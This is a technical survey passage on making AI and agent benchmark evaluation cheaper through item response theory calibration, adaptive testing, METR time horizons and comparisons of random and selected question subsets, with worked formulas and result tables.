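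To bring the error down to 7 points, the adaptive test needed 141,000 tokens without weighting questions by token use and 22,000 with it, about 85% fewer. Random selection needed almost 400,000. With the weighting, the test largely stopped choosing token-heavy algebra problems and chose more questions on reading comprehension and general knowledge. Simply choosing the questions that used the fewest tokens worked much worse, since many of them provided little information about ability.

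The absolute amounts are tiny for agent evaluation. An average run on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard used nearly as many tokens as the entire test without cost weighting. The potential savings in dollars are therefore much larger for agents, but so is the risk that cheap tasks measure different abilities than expensive ones. Krumdick and colleagues left reasoning models out of their main analysis, and most of their questions were short, with clear answers. They caution that long tasks with many steps or complex tool use may require abilities that their questions hardly measure. On an agent benchmark, a rule that favors cheap tasks would tend to avoid those long tasks, so predictions for them would depend on how well agents' success on short tasks carries over to long ones.

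## Where task difficulties come from and how far to trust them

Evaluators have to calibrate the task pool before they can run an adaptive test, usually using a response matrix of earlier agents' results. Pass rates alone are a poor guide to difficulty, because the agents that attempted a task may have been unusually weak or strong. Evaluators therefore estimate the tasks' difficulties and the earlier agents' abilities together.

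### Calibration from earlier results

The simplest procedure starts with rough difficulties and uses them to estimate each agent's ability. It then holds the abilities fixed, re-estimates the difficulties, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing. But each added agent adds another ability to estimate, and errors in the abilities can distort the difficulties no matter how many agents there are. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026), an audit of a large question benchmark, rejects the procedure for this reason. Other methods avoid the problem by assuming that abilities follow some distribution, commonly a bell curve, and averaging over it.

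The number of agents limits how precisely task difficulties can be estimated. Under the Rasch model, a result gives as much information about the task's difficulty as about the agent's ability. With J agents, the standard error of a task's difficulty is at least 2/√J logits.

| Agents in the response matrix | Smallest possible standard error of a difficulty, in logits |
|---|---|
| 14 | 0.53 |
| 30 | 0.37 |
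| 128 | 0.18 |
| 500 | 0.09 |
| 1,000 | 0.06 |

These are best cases, which assume that each agent's ability is already known and that it has an even chance of passing the task. Educational test makers can calibrate their questions on thousands of students, but data on agents is scarcer. A textbook from the Stanford AIMS Lab lists task-level results for 128 agents on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench, but for only 14 agents on the 812 tasks of WebArena, a benchmark of website tasks. Ge and colleagues point out that many major agent benchmarks don't publish task-level results at all. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that they should.

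Some question benchmarks also have few results per question. Zhou, Huang and colleagues calibrated 41,871 questions in *Lost in Benchmarks?* using the answers of 12 language models. Under the Rasch model, 12 results per question could distinguish at most 13 levels of difficulty, one for each possible number of correct answers.

The MMLU audit had far more data, with 1,000 models and 14,042 questions. When its researchers calibrated two random groups of 500 models separately, the two sets of difficulties correlated at 0.99. But only 869 of the models were distinct, and they came from just 50 combinations of model family and size. The researchers consider this overlap harmless when difficulties are estimated from so many models. It would matter more on a leaderboard of 30 agents, half of them built on versions of the same model. The effective number of agents would be well below 30, and the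 errors would be larger than those in the table.

Gaps in the matrix seem to be a smaller problem. In *BRIDGE*, Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026) combined several agent benchmarks and had results for only 51% of the possible model-task pairs. When they deleted half of these results at random and recalibrated, the new difficulties had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the original ones. When they deleted 70%, the correlation was still 0.94. However, the tasks ranged from single computer operations to research projects lasting hours. Over such a wide range, the overall ranking can stay almost the same while the difficulties of similar tasks shift considerably.

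If every agent has failed a task, its difficulty has no finite estimate without a prior. The same is true of the ability of an agent that has passed every task. When Liu and colleagues analyzed Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, they therefore dropped all tasks that no model had solved. An auditor who follows this rule can lose tail-risk tasks from the pool.

### What goes wrong with small and uneven samples

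Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, tested how well calibration works on the kind of data that AI benchmarks produce. They took question properties and ability distributions from six widely used language-model benchmarks and simulated new response matrices from them under three IRT models. Since they had set the true values themselves, they could check what each estimation tool recovered. They ran 18,000 simulated conditions with four tools:

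- Marginal maximum likelihood averages over an assumed distribution of abilities and finds the most probable question properties.
- Markov chain Monte Carlo draws many plausible sets of abilities and question properties, which shows how uncertain they are but takes a long time.
- Variational inference replaces that slow sampling with a simpler approximation.
- The pseudo-Siamese estimator, which Zhou and colleagues used, trains one neural network on the models and another on the questions.

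The classical tools could require too much computation to be feasible on large benchmarks. The tools that could handle large benchmarks sometimes gave unreliable estimates of question properties and model rankings when there were few models or when the models' abilities did not follow a bell curve.

Agent benchmarks are rarely too large for the slower tools. A matrix of 128 agents and 89 tasks is tiny compared with those of question benchmarks. Liu and colleagues used Markov chain Monte Carlo, while Ge and colleagues used variational inference. The shortage of agents is harder to fix, and no choice of software fully makes up for it.

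Agents' abilities are also unlikely to follow a bell curve. A leaderboard may contain a cluster of old agents, a cluster built on the newest models and little in between. *Multidimensional Item Response Theory under General Latent Distributions* (2026) compares two standard estimators with a new one that does not assume a bell curve. In simulations, all three did about equally well when abilities followed a bell curve, but the new one estimated the question properties clearly more accurately when abilities formed clusters or had more extreme values.

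Errors in discrimination are especially harmful because an adaptive test favors tasks with high estimates. With few agents, some tasks get a high estimate by luck, and the test picks those first. Suppose a task has an estimated discrimination of 2 and a true discrimination of 1. For an agent with an even chance of passing, the test counts 1.00 unit of information when the task provides only 0.25. A test made up of such tasks would report a standard error half its true size. With a few dozen agents, the cruder Rasch model may be the safer choice because it doesn't estimate a separate discrimination for each task.

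### Predicting difficulty from the task itself

An auditor who has just written a set of private tasks has no response matrix for them. Ge and colleagues tried to predict the difficulty of coding tasks without running any agents on them. They calibrated a Rasch model on tasks with known results, then fitted a linear formula that predicts a task's difficulty from a numerical description of it.

These numbers came from two methods. One used a language model's internal representation of the task's text. In the other, a language model graded the task on 15 criteria, such as how much specialist knowledge it requires and how easily an agent can check its own work. Both methods could use the reference solution as well as the problem statement, and the grading could also use the tests and the state of the code repository.

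Ge and colleagues measured how well each method predicts results using the AUC, the probability that the method gives a randomly chosen pass a higher predicted chance of success than a randomly chosen failure. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. In the table, the simple baseline uses only past success rates. The last column shows an IRT model fitted to all the results, including those it predicts, so its AUC is an upper limit.

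| What was new | Benchmark | Simple baseline | Best prediction from task content | IRT with all results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some tasks | SWE-bench Verified | 0.718 | 0.841 | 0.945 |
| Some tasks | SWE-bench Pro | 0.656 | 0.763 | 0.918 |
| Some tasks | GSO | 0.718 | 0.787 | 0.916 |
| Some tasks | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0.732 | 0.794 | 0.932 |
| The whole benchmark | SWE-bench Pro | 0.571 | 0.696 | 0.913 |
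| The whole benchmark | GSO | 0.637 | 0.743 | 0.912 |

The predictions close 31% to 54% of the gap between the baseline and the upper limit. They are useful for sorting a draft benchmark into easy and hard tasks. Ge and colleagues recommend treating predictions for a new benchmark as a coarse first estimate and refining them once some agents have run.

The problem statement often doesn't show what makes a task difficult. On GSO, where an agent has to speed up a program almost as much as an expert did, the graded criteria gave an AUC of 0.710 from the problem statement alone and 0.774 with all sources. Most of that gain disappeared when the reference solution was left out. On Terminal-Bench, the additional sources hardly helped.

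Predicted difficulties can also all be off by the same amount without changing the AUC, because the order of the predictions stays the same. If every task on a new benchmark is one logit harder than predicted, an agent tested on it will appear one logit weaker than it is, compared with agents tested elsewhere. An auditor could correct this by first running a few agents of known ability on the new tasks.

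### Splitting ability between model and scaffold

Leaderboards for different benchmarks seldom list the same agents, which makes it hard to combine their results into one large response matrix. The same language models and scaffolds appear on several of them, though, in different combinations. Ge and colleagues therefore replaced the agent's single ability with a sum:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θₘ + θₛ − b)))

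Here θₘ is the language model's ability and θₛ is the scaffold's contribution. Suppose a model has an ability of 1.0, and two scaffolds contribute 0.5 and −0.3. On a task of difficulty 1, the model has a 62% chance of passing with the first scaffold and a 43% chance with the second. An evaluator who has estimated the model's ability from runs with the first scaffold, and the second scaffold's contribution from runs with other models, can calculate the 43% without any new runs.

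This worked well for new combinations of known parts. On SWE-bench Verified, the AUC was 0.930, compared with 0.852 for a baseline that used each task's average pass rate and 0.949 for IRT with all results. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the three values were 0.923, 0.839 and 0.935. In another experiment, Ge and colleagues showed that the estimate can give an adaptive test a better starting point than 0.

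Auditors testing an unreleased model benefit less, because the method can't make predictions for a model or scaffold missing from the earlier data. It also excludes agents that combine several language models or don't disclose which one they use. These auditors can still use the larger pool of calibration data, since results from many scaffolds can help estimate the task difficulties. If the scaffold's contribution is already known, they only need to measure the new model's ability.

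### Human working time as a difficulty scale

METR's time-horizon method takes its difficulties from people instead of agents. It assumes that a task is harder for an agent if it takes a skilled human longer. METR (2026) gives the formula as

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

where t is the time a human needs for the task and h is the agent's time horizon, the task length at which it has an even chance of passing. This has the same form as the two-parameter model, with ln h as the ability and ln t as the difficulty, but the slope β belongs to the agent and not to the task. Suppose an agent has a horizon of 12 hours and a slope of 0.6. It has an 82% chance on a one-hour task, and its chance falls to 50% at 12 hours. When METR tried giving all agents the same slope, predictions for tasks it had held back improved, and the formula became a Rasch model with human time as the difficulty.

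Because the difficulties are known in advance, METR can fit each agent separately and needs no response matrix. But it needs human completion times, which are noisy. METR takes the geometric mean of successful timed attempts, or uses an estimate by a researcher or expert if a task has no usable attempts. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that 29% of the 228 tasks have such estimates. METR found that about 80% of individual attempts were within a factor of 3 of a task's true length, and 80% of the estimates were within a factor of 4.

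In METR's model of this noise, the logarithm of an estimated time has a standard deviation of 1.05. At a slope of 0.6, this gives an error of 0.63 logits, about as large as the smallest possible error from calibrating on ten agents. Human time is therefore a reasonable substitute when almost no agents have attempted a task, but it adds little once several dozen have. The calculation assumes that human time, if measured perfectly, would match the difficulty for agents exactly.

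The BRIDGE study by Liu and colleagues tested this match by fitting a two-parameter model to agents' results and comparing the resulting difficulties with METR's human times. Difficulty rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of human time, and each additional unit of difficulty corresponded to 2.26 times as much human time. Human time accounted for 81% of the variation in difficulty (R² = 0.81), so predicting a task's difficulty from human time still leaves a typical error of 0.44 standard deviations.

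Liu and colleagues used the line to estimate human times for benchmarks without exact ones. On Cybench, 92% of the estimates were between half and twice the first human team's recorded solving time, but the R² was only 0.45. An adaptive test would use the line in reverse, to get starting difficulties from human times. The Cybench result suggests that these difficulties would separate short tasks from very long ones fairly well, but would be much less reliable among tasks with similar human times.

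Nguyen and Fithian found this kind of problem in METR's data. They reanalyzed the results of 26 AI systems, fitting a flexible curve instead of a straight line to the relationship between how long a task takes a human and how difficult it is for AI systems. The curve was nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes. A 25-minute task was hardly more difficult than a 3-minute one, although METR's formula treats it as much harder. Outside that range, the curve was close to METR's straight line, so the flat stretch mostly affects measurements of older, weaker systems.

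Their model also combines both sources of difficulty estimates. It starts with an estimate based on how long a task takes humans, then adjusts it using the results of every AI system that attempted the task. An evaluator could instead start with Ge and colleagues' predictions from task content and let the agents' results gradually outweigh them.

METR keeps revising its difficulty scale. In January 2026, it expanded the suite from 170 to 228 tasks and changed the human time estimates of 26 existing tasks (METR, 2026). Kinniment and colleagues published a further update in November. Difficulty still depends on human time, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) explains, but the suite now includes more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take humans far longer than the original tasks. Human times are hardest to measure for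 very long tasks, since few people can spend weeks on an attempt.

Errors in the times affect some conclusions more than others. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the horizons under different treatments of the human data. Including failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, but their doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. An error that affects all tasks similarly shifts the whole scale and mostly preserves comparisons between agents. Errors in individual tasks' times are worse for an adaptive test, because they lead it to choose tasks that are too easy or too hard for the agent.

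### When the assumptions behind IRT fail

Even accurate difficulties are of limited use if the IRT model misrepresents how agents succeed and fail. Most of the methods above assume that a single ability accounts for an agent's results. METR's data on Claude Opus 4.6 show how an unusual strength can distort an estimate of that ability. The model's time horizon was about 12 hours on all tasks and 7 hours without the publicly available ones. The drop came almost entirely from removing RE-Bench, a small group of AI research tasks in which the agent has to optimize something. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR thought the high scores reflected real skill at such work. An adaptive test that chose many optimization tasks would have overestimated Opus 4.6's ability on other tasks.

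The gap may be wider for tasks that require judgment. In METR's November update, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers considered none of them useful. Progress on automatically checked coding tasks would have been a poor predictor of that result.

Safety tests fit a single scale even less well. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* analyzes the answers of 192 language models to more than 5,000 questions from eight safety benchmarks. It identifies three separate abilities and finds that models that do better on some benchmarks tend to do worse on others. A single "safety ability" would predict some of these results in the wrong direction. Evaluators can look for such patterns with item factor analysis, which examines which tasks agents tend to pass or fail together. This requires task-level results from many agents, so it is hardest to do when calibration data are scarce.

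*Position* (2025), a paper on theories of AI capability, points out that under the two-parameter model, two AI models with the same accuracy can get different ability estimates if they fail on questions with different discriminations. An auditor who publishes an ability estimate should explain that it isn't simply a converted pass rate.

IRT's assumption that results are independent clearly fails for repeated runs of the same task. If the runs in METR's data were independent, Nguyen and Fithian calculate, about 60% of the sets of repeated runs would consist entirely of passes or entirely of failures. The actual share was 83%. Their model includes a correlation ρ between runs of the same task, and n runs are then worth only

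n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, six runs provide as much information as 1.7 independent runs.

Related tasks cause a similar problem. METR's suite has about 230 tasks in 80 families, some with as many as 20 tasks. METR divides each task's weight by the square root of its family's size, so a family of 16 tasks counts as much as four unrelated tasks. An adaptive test needs a similar correction.

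Finally, calibration assumes that a task is equally difficult in every scaffold. Ge and colleagues' sum allows one scaffold to be better than another, but only by the same number of logits on every task. Suppose a new scaffold has no web browser and a quarter of the tasks require one. The statistical model can only represent the scaffold as somewhat worse on every task, so it will predict too many passes on the browser tasks and too few on the rest.

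On existing coding benchmarks, the simplification reduced accuracy only slightly on average. Ge and colleagues caution that this may change as companies train models together with specialized scaffolds, since a model could then gain much more from its own scaffold than from others. Auditors often adjust a scaffold for the model they are testing, which makes the old difficulty estimates less reliable. They can check these estimates by running the models from a few earlier agents in the new scaffold. If the order of difficulty changes noticeably, the tasks need to be recalibrated before an adaptive test uses them.

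## What compression of question benchmarks has shown

Most research on shorter tests uses question benchmarks, where a model answers each question once and public leaderboards hold results for hundreds or thousands of models. The survey *Are We Testing Too Much?* reviews 119 papers and dates the field's rapid growth to 2024. A small part of a benchmark is usually enough to estimate a new model's full score if the model resembles those already tested. Researchers disagree about how much better carefully chosen questions work than a random sample. Many methods become much less accurate when the new model is stronger than the earlier ones.

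### Fixed subsets built from past results

Much of this work started from tinyBenchmarks (2024). Polo and colleagues grouped similar questions and kept about 100 representative ones per benchmark, using the same set for every model. They then estimated full scores with the p-IRT and gp-IRT formulas.

To choose questions for *metabench*, Kipnis and colleagues (2025) fitted an IRT model, divided the range of abilities into as many bins as there were questions to keep, and took the most informative question for each bin. A flexible regression curve then converts the results into a score. Because the subset includes some questions suited to weak models and some suited to strong ones, any single model gets many questions that reveal little about it, which an adaptive test would skip.

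### What adaptive choice adds

Hofmann and colleagues compared their adaptive test, Fluid Benchmarking, with both of these subsets. They calibrated a two-parameter model for each of six benchmarks on 102 language models. They then tested six other models at 61 to 94 points each during training, which gave 2,802 combinations of training stage and benchmark.

Researchers examined whether a short test on one benchmark predicts a model's rank on another benchmark meant to measure the same ability. They also measured how much results fluctuate during training by adding up the sizes of the changes between consecutive stages and dividing by the overall change. A perfectly steady rise would give a value of about 1.

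| Measure (lower is better) | Method | 10 questions | 50 | 100 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error in predicted rank | Random sample, pass rate | 20.0 | 15.2 | 16.9 | 9.1 |
| Error in predicted rank | Random sample, IRT ability | 14.1 | 11.1 | 10.6 | 8.4 |
| Error in predicted rank | Adaptive test | 10.1 | 8.8 | 8.7 | 8.3 |
| Fluctuation | Random sample, pass rate | 29.0 | 19.1 | 19.8 | 10.2 |
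| Fluctuation | Random sample, IRT ability | 18.2 | 15.7 | 17.8 | 10.9 |
| Fluctuation | Adaptive test | 10.7 | 6.5 | 6.1 | 4.9 |

With 100 questions, most of the improvement in rank comes from scoring a random sample with IRT, and choosing questions adaptively adds a smaller gain. With 500 questions, adaptive choice hardly improves the ranks. But it makes the results much steadier at every test length.

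The same pattern appears in a comparison with metabench's fixed subsets, which averaged 143 questions per benchmark. An adaptive test of the same length had almost the same rank error (8.6, compared with 8.7 for metabench) but much lower fluctuation (5.5, compared with 17.9). Testing adaptively would have given an auditor almost no advantage in ranking finished models, but it would have made a single model's progress through training much easier to follow.

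Adaptive selection also avoided mislabeled questions. On MMLU, a random sample of 100 questions contained 0.75 mislabeled ones on average, and the adaptive test contained 0.01. In one training run, the number of questions needed for a set precision rose from about 20 at the start to more than 80 midway, so a fixed-length test would have been too long at some stages or too short at others.

Truong and colleagues' Rasch calibration of 183 models serves the same purpose for HELM, a broad collection of language-model benchmarks. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes ATLAS, an adaptive test developed with data from more than 3,000 models on a public leaderboard, 90% of them used for calibration and 10% for testing. Its IRT model sets a minimum chance of a correct answer to account for lucky guesses. At each step, the test picks at random from the five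 most informative questions, so that it doesn't rely too much on one type. It uses at least 30 questions and stops when the standard error of the ability estimate falls below a chosen limit, or after 500 questions.

The best-known result is that 41 questions from a pool of about 5,600 were enough for the HellaSwag benchmark. The table shows how accurate the tests were with a standard error limit of 0.1. Ability errors are in IRT scale units, and score errors are in percentage points.

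| Benchmark | Questions in adaptive test | Ability error, adaptive | Ability error, 100 random questions | Score error, adaptive | Score error, 100 random questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande | 70 | 0.155 | 0.167 | 4.8 | 4.9 |
| TruthfulQA | 48 | 0.064 | 0.103 | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| HellaSwag | 41 | 0.157 | 0.240 | 2.0 | 2.4 |

A random sample of 100 questions, scored with IRT, estimated the full score almost as well as the adaptive test, which used 30 to 59 fewer questions per model. That reduction is much smaller than the cut of more than 99% from 5,600 questions to 41. The adaptive test had a clearer advantage in estimating ability, especially on HellaSwag and TruthfulQA.

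The stopping rule relied on a standard error that understated the actual error on HellaSwag and WinoGrande. If the standard error were 0.1 and errors followed a bell curve, the average error in ability would be about 0.08, but it was nearly twice that on both benchmarks. Raising the limit to 0.3 shortened the HellaSwag test to the minimum of 30 questions but only increased the average error from 0.157 to 0.165. Overestimated discriminations may be one reason the standard error was too low. An auditor should therefore check a test's reported standard error against full evaluations of some earlier models.

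Before calibrating, Li and colleagues removed questions that more than 95% of models answered correctly and questions on which nearly all models had the same result. They also removed any question whose results correlated below 0.1 with the models' total scores. This excludes questions with negative discrimination, which stronger models fail more often than weaker ones, for example because the answer key is wrong. Such a filter is suitable for measuring general ability, but it can remove a valid question that only a few unusual models answer correctly.

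Ranking by ability instead of accuracy moved 23% of models by more than ten places on the math benchmark GSM8K, and 31% on HellaSwag. Two models that both scored 83.3% on WinoGrande had abilities of 1.2 and 0.6, because one did better on hard questions and the other on easy ones. Li and colleagues see this as evidence that ability distinguishes models that accuracy can't. The two rankings were still very similar, with correlations of 0.99 and 0.96 between ability and accuracy. Among thousands of models, many have nearly the same score, so a move of ten places can reflect a very small difference in score.

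They also checked how well the IRT models fit the data. ATLAS had an acceptable or good fit on all five benchmarks, while metabench fitted poorly on TruthfulQA. For tinyBenchmarks, they report values in the hundreds on a statistic where anything above 0.1 indicates a poor fit. Values that extreme may mean the calculation failed, so they are weak evidence of how badly the model fits.

### How good is a random sample?

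If a random sample of questions is nearly as good as a selected one, an evaluator does not need to select questions. The most thorough comparison is *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025), which covers 11 methods, none of them adaptive, and 19 benchmarks, with at least 84 models per benchmark. In each of 100 random splits, each method used past results from three quarters of the models and estimated the full scores of the others from 50 questions.

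One of the best methods was also one of the simplest. It draws 50 questions at random and uses past results to fit a ridge regression, a linear formula with a penalty on large weights, that predicts the full score from those 50 answers. This reduced the error from 4.8 percentage points for a plain average to 2.9. Trying 10,000 random samples and keeping the best reduced the error only slightly further, to 2.7. Zhang and colleagues conclude that learning how the sample relates to the full score matters much more than which questions are in it.

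They then repeated the experiment using past results from only the weakest half of the models, and tested the methods on the strongest 30%. The table gives the average errors in percentage points. The last row is a correction explained below.

| Method | Similar models, 50 questions | Similar models, 200 | Stronger models, 50 | Stronger models, 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample, plain average | 4.8 | 2.1 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
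| Random sample with regression | 2.9 | 1.5 | 13.6 | 11.1 |
| Best of 10,000 samples with regression | 2.7 | 1.4 | 12.8 | 11.1 |
| p-IRT | 3.5 | 1.3 | 5.1 | 3.0 |
| gp-IRT | 3.3 | 1.4 | 4.7 | 2.5 |
| AIPW correction | 3.3 | 1.8 | 4.0 | 2.0 |

For similar models, a plain average would need between 100 and 200 questions to match regression with 50. Zhang and colleagues write that random sampling with twice the data beats every method, but in their averaged results the plain average was off by 3.3 points with 100 questions, while the best methods were off by 2.7 to 2.9 with 50. They are still right that the advantage is modest, a factor of two or three rather than a hundred.

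Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026) argue in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* that the choice of questions does matter. Their method picks questions that say a lot about the full score without repeating one another. It uses mutual information, written I, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. At each step it adds the question i with the highest value of

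I(question i, full score) / average I(question i, questions already chosen)

A regression that also uses pairs of questions then predicts the full score. With 30 past models and a tenth of each benchmark's questions, the average error was 1.5 points, compared with 1.9 for gp-IRT and 2.8 for a random sample. With very few past models, the method did poorly because it could not identify the informative questions, and gp-IRT's representative questions gave the lowest errors.

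### Models stronger than the calibration set

Bowyer and colleagues also tested their method on stronger models across seven benchmarks, using past results from the weaker half of the models. The percentage of pairs in the table is calculated from their Kendall rank correlations.

| Method | Error, similar models | Error, stronger models | Pairs in correct order, similar | Pairs in correct order, stronger |
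|---|---|---|---|---|
| Their selection and regression | 1.5 | 10.5 | 92% | 76% |
| gp-IRT | 1.9 | 3.7 | 90% | 87% |
| Random sample, plain average | 2.8 | 3.1 | 88% | 88% |
| AIPW correction | 2.4 | 2.9 | 88% | 88% |

The method that was most accurate for models similar to those in the past results had the largest error of any method in the table on stronger models, and its rankings were also less accurate. Adding somewhat stronger models to the past results, which then covered the weakest 70% of models, only reduced its error to 7.6 points.

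This happens partly because a regression pulls unusual results toward the average of past models. Suppose past models scored 45% on average, with a standard deviation of 7 points, and the short test's measurement error has the same standard deviation. Half of any deviation from 45% is then probably error, so the best prediction lies halfway between the short-test score and 45%. This correction is sensible for a model from the same population, but a much stronger model that scores 85% on both the short test and the full benchmark gets a prediction of 65%. Regressions on individual questions are more complicated, but Bowyer and colleagues found that they also tend to predict too low for the best models and too high for the worst.

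Adding questions doesn't solve the problem. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, going from 50 to 200 questions more than halved the error of the plain average for stronger models, but the error of regression fell only from 13.6 to 11.1 points, and most of that error was systematic.

The choice of questions can make a short test less accurate for models much stronger than the past ones. Bowyer and colleagues' method mostly selects questions that were of medium difficulty for past models, since those questions separate the models best. A much stronger model may answer all of them correctly, so the short test can't show whether it would score 80% or 95% on the full benchmark.

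The patterns of which model passes which question change as well. Zhang and colleagues measured the similarity between two models as

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

where agreement means that both models pass a question or both fail it. If two models each score 80% and their results are independent, they agree on 68% of questions by chance. If they actually agree on 84%, their similarity is 0.16/0.32, or 0.5. On most benchmarks, the less a new model resembled the past ones, the larger the error of the regression. The plain average showed no such pattern, because it doesn't use past results.

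A new developer or model family seems to affect error less than a jump in model strength does. When Bowyer and colleagues held out entire families, such as Qwen or Llama, their method's error stayed at 1.5 points, while gp-IRT's rose from 1.8 to 2.1. The held-out models were new to the method but not unusually strong, so the patterns it had learned still applied.

The IRT methods worked much better than regression for stronger models. With 50 questions, gp-IRT was about as accurate as the plain average. This is encouraging for adaptive testing, which also relies on IRT, but gp-IRT used representative questions that covered the whole range of difficulty. An adaptive test would quickly move a very strong model to the hardest questions, for which past results provide the least information. Hofmann and colleagues point out that the questions no calibration model has solved all get practically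 the same difficulty. A model strong enough to reach them could solve half or nearly all of them, and IRT would provide no good way to tell which of the solved questions were harder. Like Polo and colleagues, they recommend updating the calibration regularly.

Neither of the adaptive studies above tested this situation directly. Li and colleagues designed their calibration and test sets to have similar distributions of ability. Hofmann and colleagues chose test models whose training stages were public, and did not hold out the strongest models. Their results show how well adaptive tests work for models within the range of ability covered by calibration.

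An auditor will rarely face as large a gap as in these experiments, because the calibration set can include the new model's immediate predecessor. *Random Is Almost Enough?* (Ling, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports a milder test, with calibration on older models and testing on newer ones. tinyBenchmarks had an error of 2.3 points, compared with 2.0 for a random sample. Newer models aren't always stronger, however, so this test doesn't isolate the stronger models that interest auditors most.

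### Why random samples do well on average but vary

Ling and colleagues explain why a random sample usually works but sometimes fails badly. Models tend to pass and fail the same questions, partly because they share training data, have similar designs and are trained on one another's outputs. A sample that happens to contain too many easy questions therefore overestimates nearly all models at once, and testing more models on the same sample doesn't average out the error.

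Suppose an evaluator draws k of N questions at random and tests M models on them. Let σ be the typical standard deviation of a single result, and ρ the average correlation between two models' results. The shared error then has a standard deviation of

s = √((N − k) / (k(N − 1))) × σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/M)

The probability that the mean absolute error exceeds a value t is at least about 2Φ(−t/s), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x.

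For a sample of 100 questions from a benchmark of 1,000, with 50 models, σ = 0.45 and ρ = 0.3, s is 2.4 percentage points, and there is at least a 4% chance that the average error exceeds 5 points. If the models' results were uncorrelated, s would be only 0.6 points and the average error would almost never exceed 5 points. For a sample of ten tasks from a benchmark of 50, which an auditor of agents might use, the same values of σ and ρ give an s of 7.2 points. The formula is only approximate for such small samples, but it suggests a chance of about one in six that the average error exceeds 10 points.

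A shared error matters mainly when an auditor compares a score with a fixed threshold, or compares models that took different samples. The correlations that cause shared errors also let an evaluator predict new results from past ones. If past models scored higher on a sample than on the rest of the benchmark, the evaluator can correct a new model's score downward. Regression and p-IRT largely do this.

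Ling and colleagues' own method, BestRand, avoids unrepresentative samples before the new model is tested:

1. Draw a pool of questions at random, four times as large as the planned test.
2. Run five earlier models, called probes, on the whole pool and record their average scores.
3. Draw 128 candidate tests from the pool at random.
4. Keep the candidate on which the probes' scores are closest to their scores on the pool.

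For a 50-question test, the five probes answer 200 questions each. Every new model then takes the same 50 questions, and the evaluator reports its plain average. BestRand makes no predictions from past results, so it has no learned formula that can fail on a stronger model. However, the probes can still miss differences in difficulty that affect only stronger models.

On 44 text benchmarks cut to a tenth of their questions, the average error was 3.2 points for random samples, 3.3 for tinyBenchmarks and 2.7 for BestRand. When the past models were weak and the new ones strong, the error was 1.7 points for BestRand and 2.0 for random samples. The improvement is modest on average, but BestRand also made very bad samples less common.

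These comparisons favor BestRand because the main experiments gave every method that uses past results only five past models. Ling and colleagues found that the best alternatives matched BestRand when they had results from hundreds or thousands of past models. With so few past models, tinyBenchmarks was no better than a random sample even for familiar models, while Zhang and colleagues found a clear advantage for the same family of methods with at least 63 past models per benchmark. An auditor with results from only a few earlier models has little reason to use anything more elaborate than a random sample checked with probes.

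### A correction that doesn't depend on good predictions

An evaluator can also use past results in a way that does limited damage if the patterns change. Augmented inverse propensity weighting (AIPW), which Zhang and colleagues adapted from other areas of statistics, starts with the new model's actual score on a random sample. It then uses predictions only to correct for a sample that is easier or harder than the rest of the benchmark. For a sample of n out of N questions:

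AIPW score = sample score + (1 − n/N) × (average prediction on untested questions − average prediction on tested questions)

The predictions come from a regression fitted separately for each new model. It is fitted to the tested questions, using past models' results to predict the new model's, and then applied to the untested questions. Suppose a model passes 60% of 50 questions from a benchmark of 500. The regression predicts an average of 60% on the tested questions and 53% on the remaining 450, so the sample was probably easier than the full benchmark. Since 0.9 of the questions are untested, the AIPW score is 60 + 0.9 × (53 − 60), or 53.7%.

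If all the predictions are ten points too low, the error cancels out because only the difference between the two averages counts. If the regression has no predictive value, its predictions are about the same for every question and the estimate stays close to the sample score. As the sample grows, the estimate approaches the true full score even if the predictions are bad, which is not guaranteed for regression on past full scores.

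AIPW's safety comes with a smaller gain in accuracy. With 50 questions, it reduced the error of a plain average by 30% for similar models and 13% for stronger ones. For the stronger models, it was better than the plain average on 18 of 19 benchmarks. With 200 questions, the reductions shrank to 12% and 2%. Bowyer and colleagues also found AIPW the most accurate method for stronger models, but its error was 2.9 points compared with 3.1 for a random sample, and the confidence intervals overlapped.

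The gain is small because it depends on the square of the correlation r between predicted and actual results. AIPW can remove at most a share of

r² / (1 + n/N)

of the variance. With a correlation of 0.5 and a tenth of the questions tested, that is 23% of the variance, which reduces the typical error by only 12%. The correlation would have to reach 0.7 to reduce the error by a quarter. It tends to be lowest for models that differ most from past ones. On the image benchmark ImageNet, AIPW with 50 questions had a lower average error than a plain average of 100, but the plain average was better for the most unusual models.

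AIPW in this form also requires a random sample, which an ordinary adaptive test doesn't provide. An evaluator can combine AIPW with adaptive testing by giving every question a known chance of selection, with higher chances for more informative questions, and weighting the results to correct for the uneven chances. *Are We Testing Too Much?* notes that very uneven weights make the estimate less precise, so the combination loses some of the efficiency of adaptive selection.

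### What should carry over to agents

The problem with stronger models should carry over to agent benchmarks, because its causes have little to do with the form of the questions. A regression fitted to weak agents will pull its estimate of a strong agent's score toward theirs, and the difficulty of tasks that no earlier agent has passed will be hard to estimate. The problem may be worse for agent benchmarks, because there are fewer past agents to use in estimating the difficulty of the hardest tasks.

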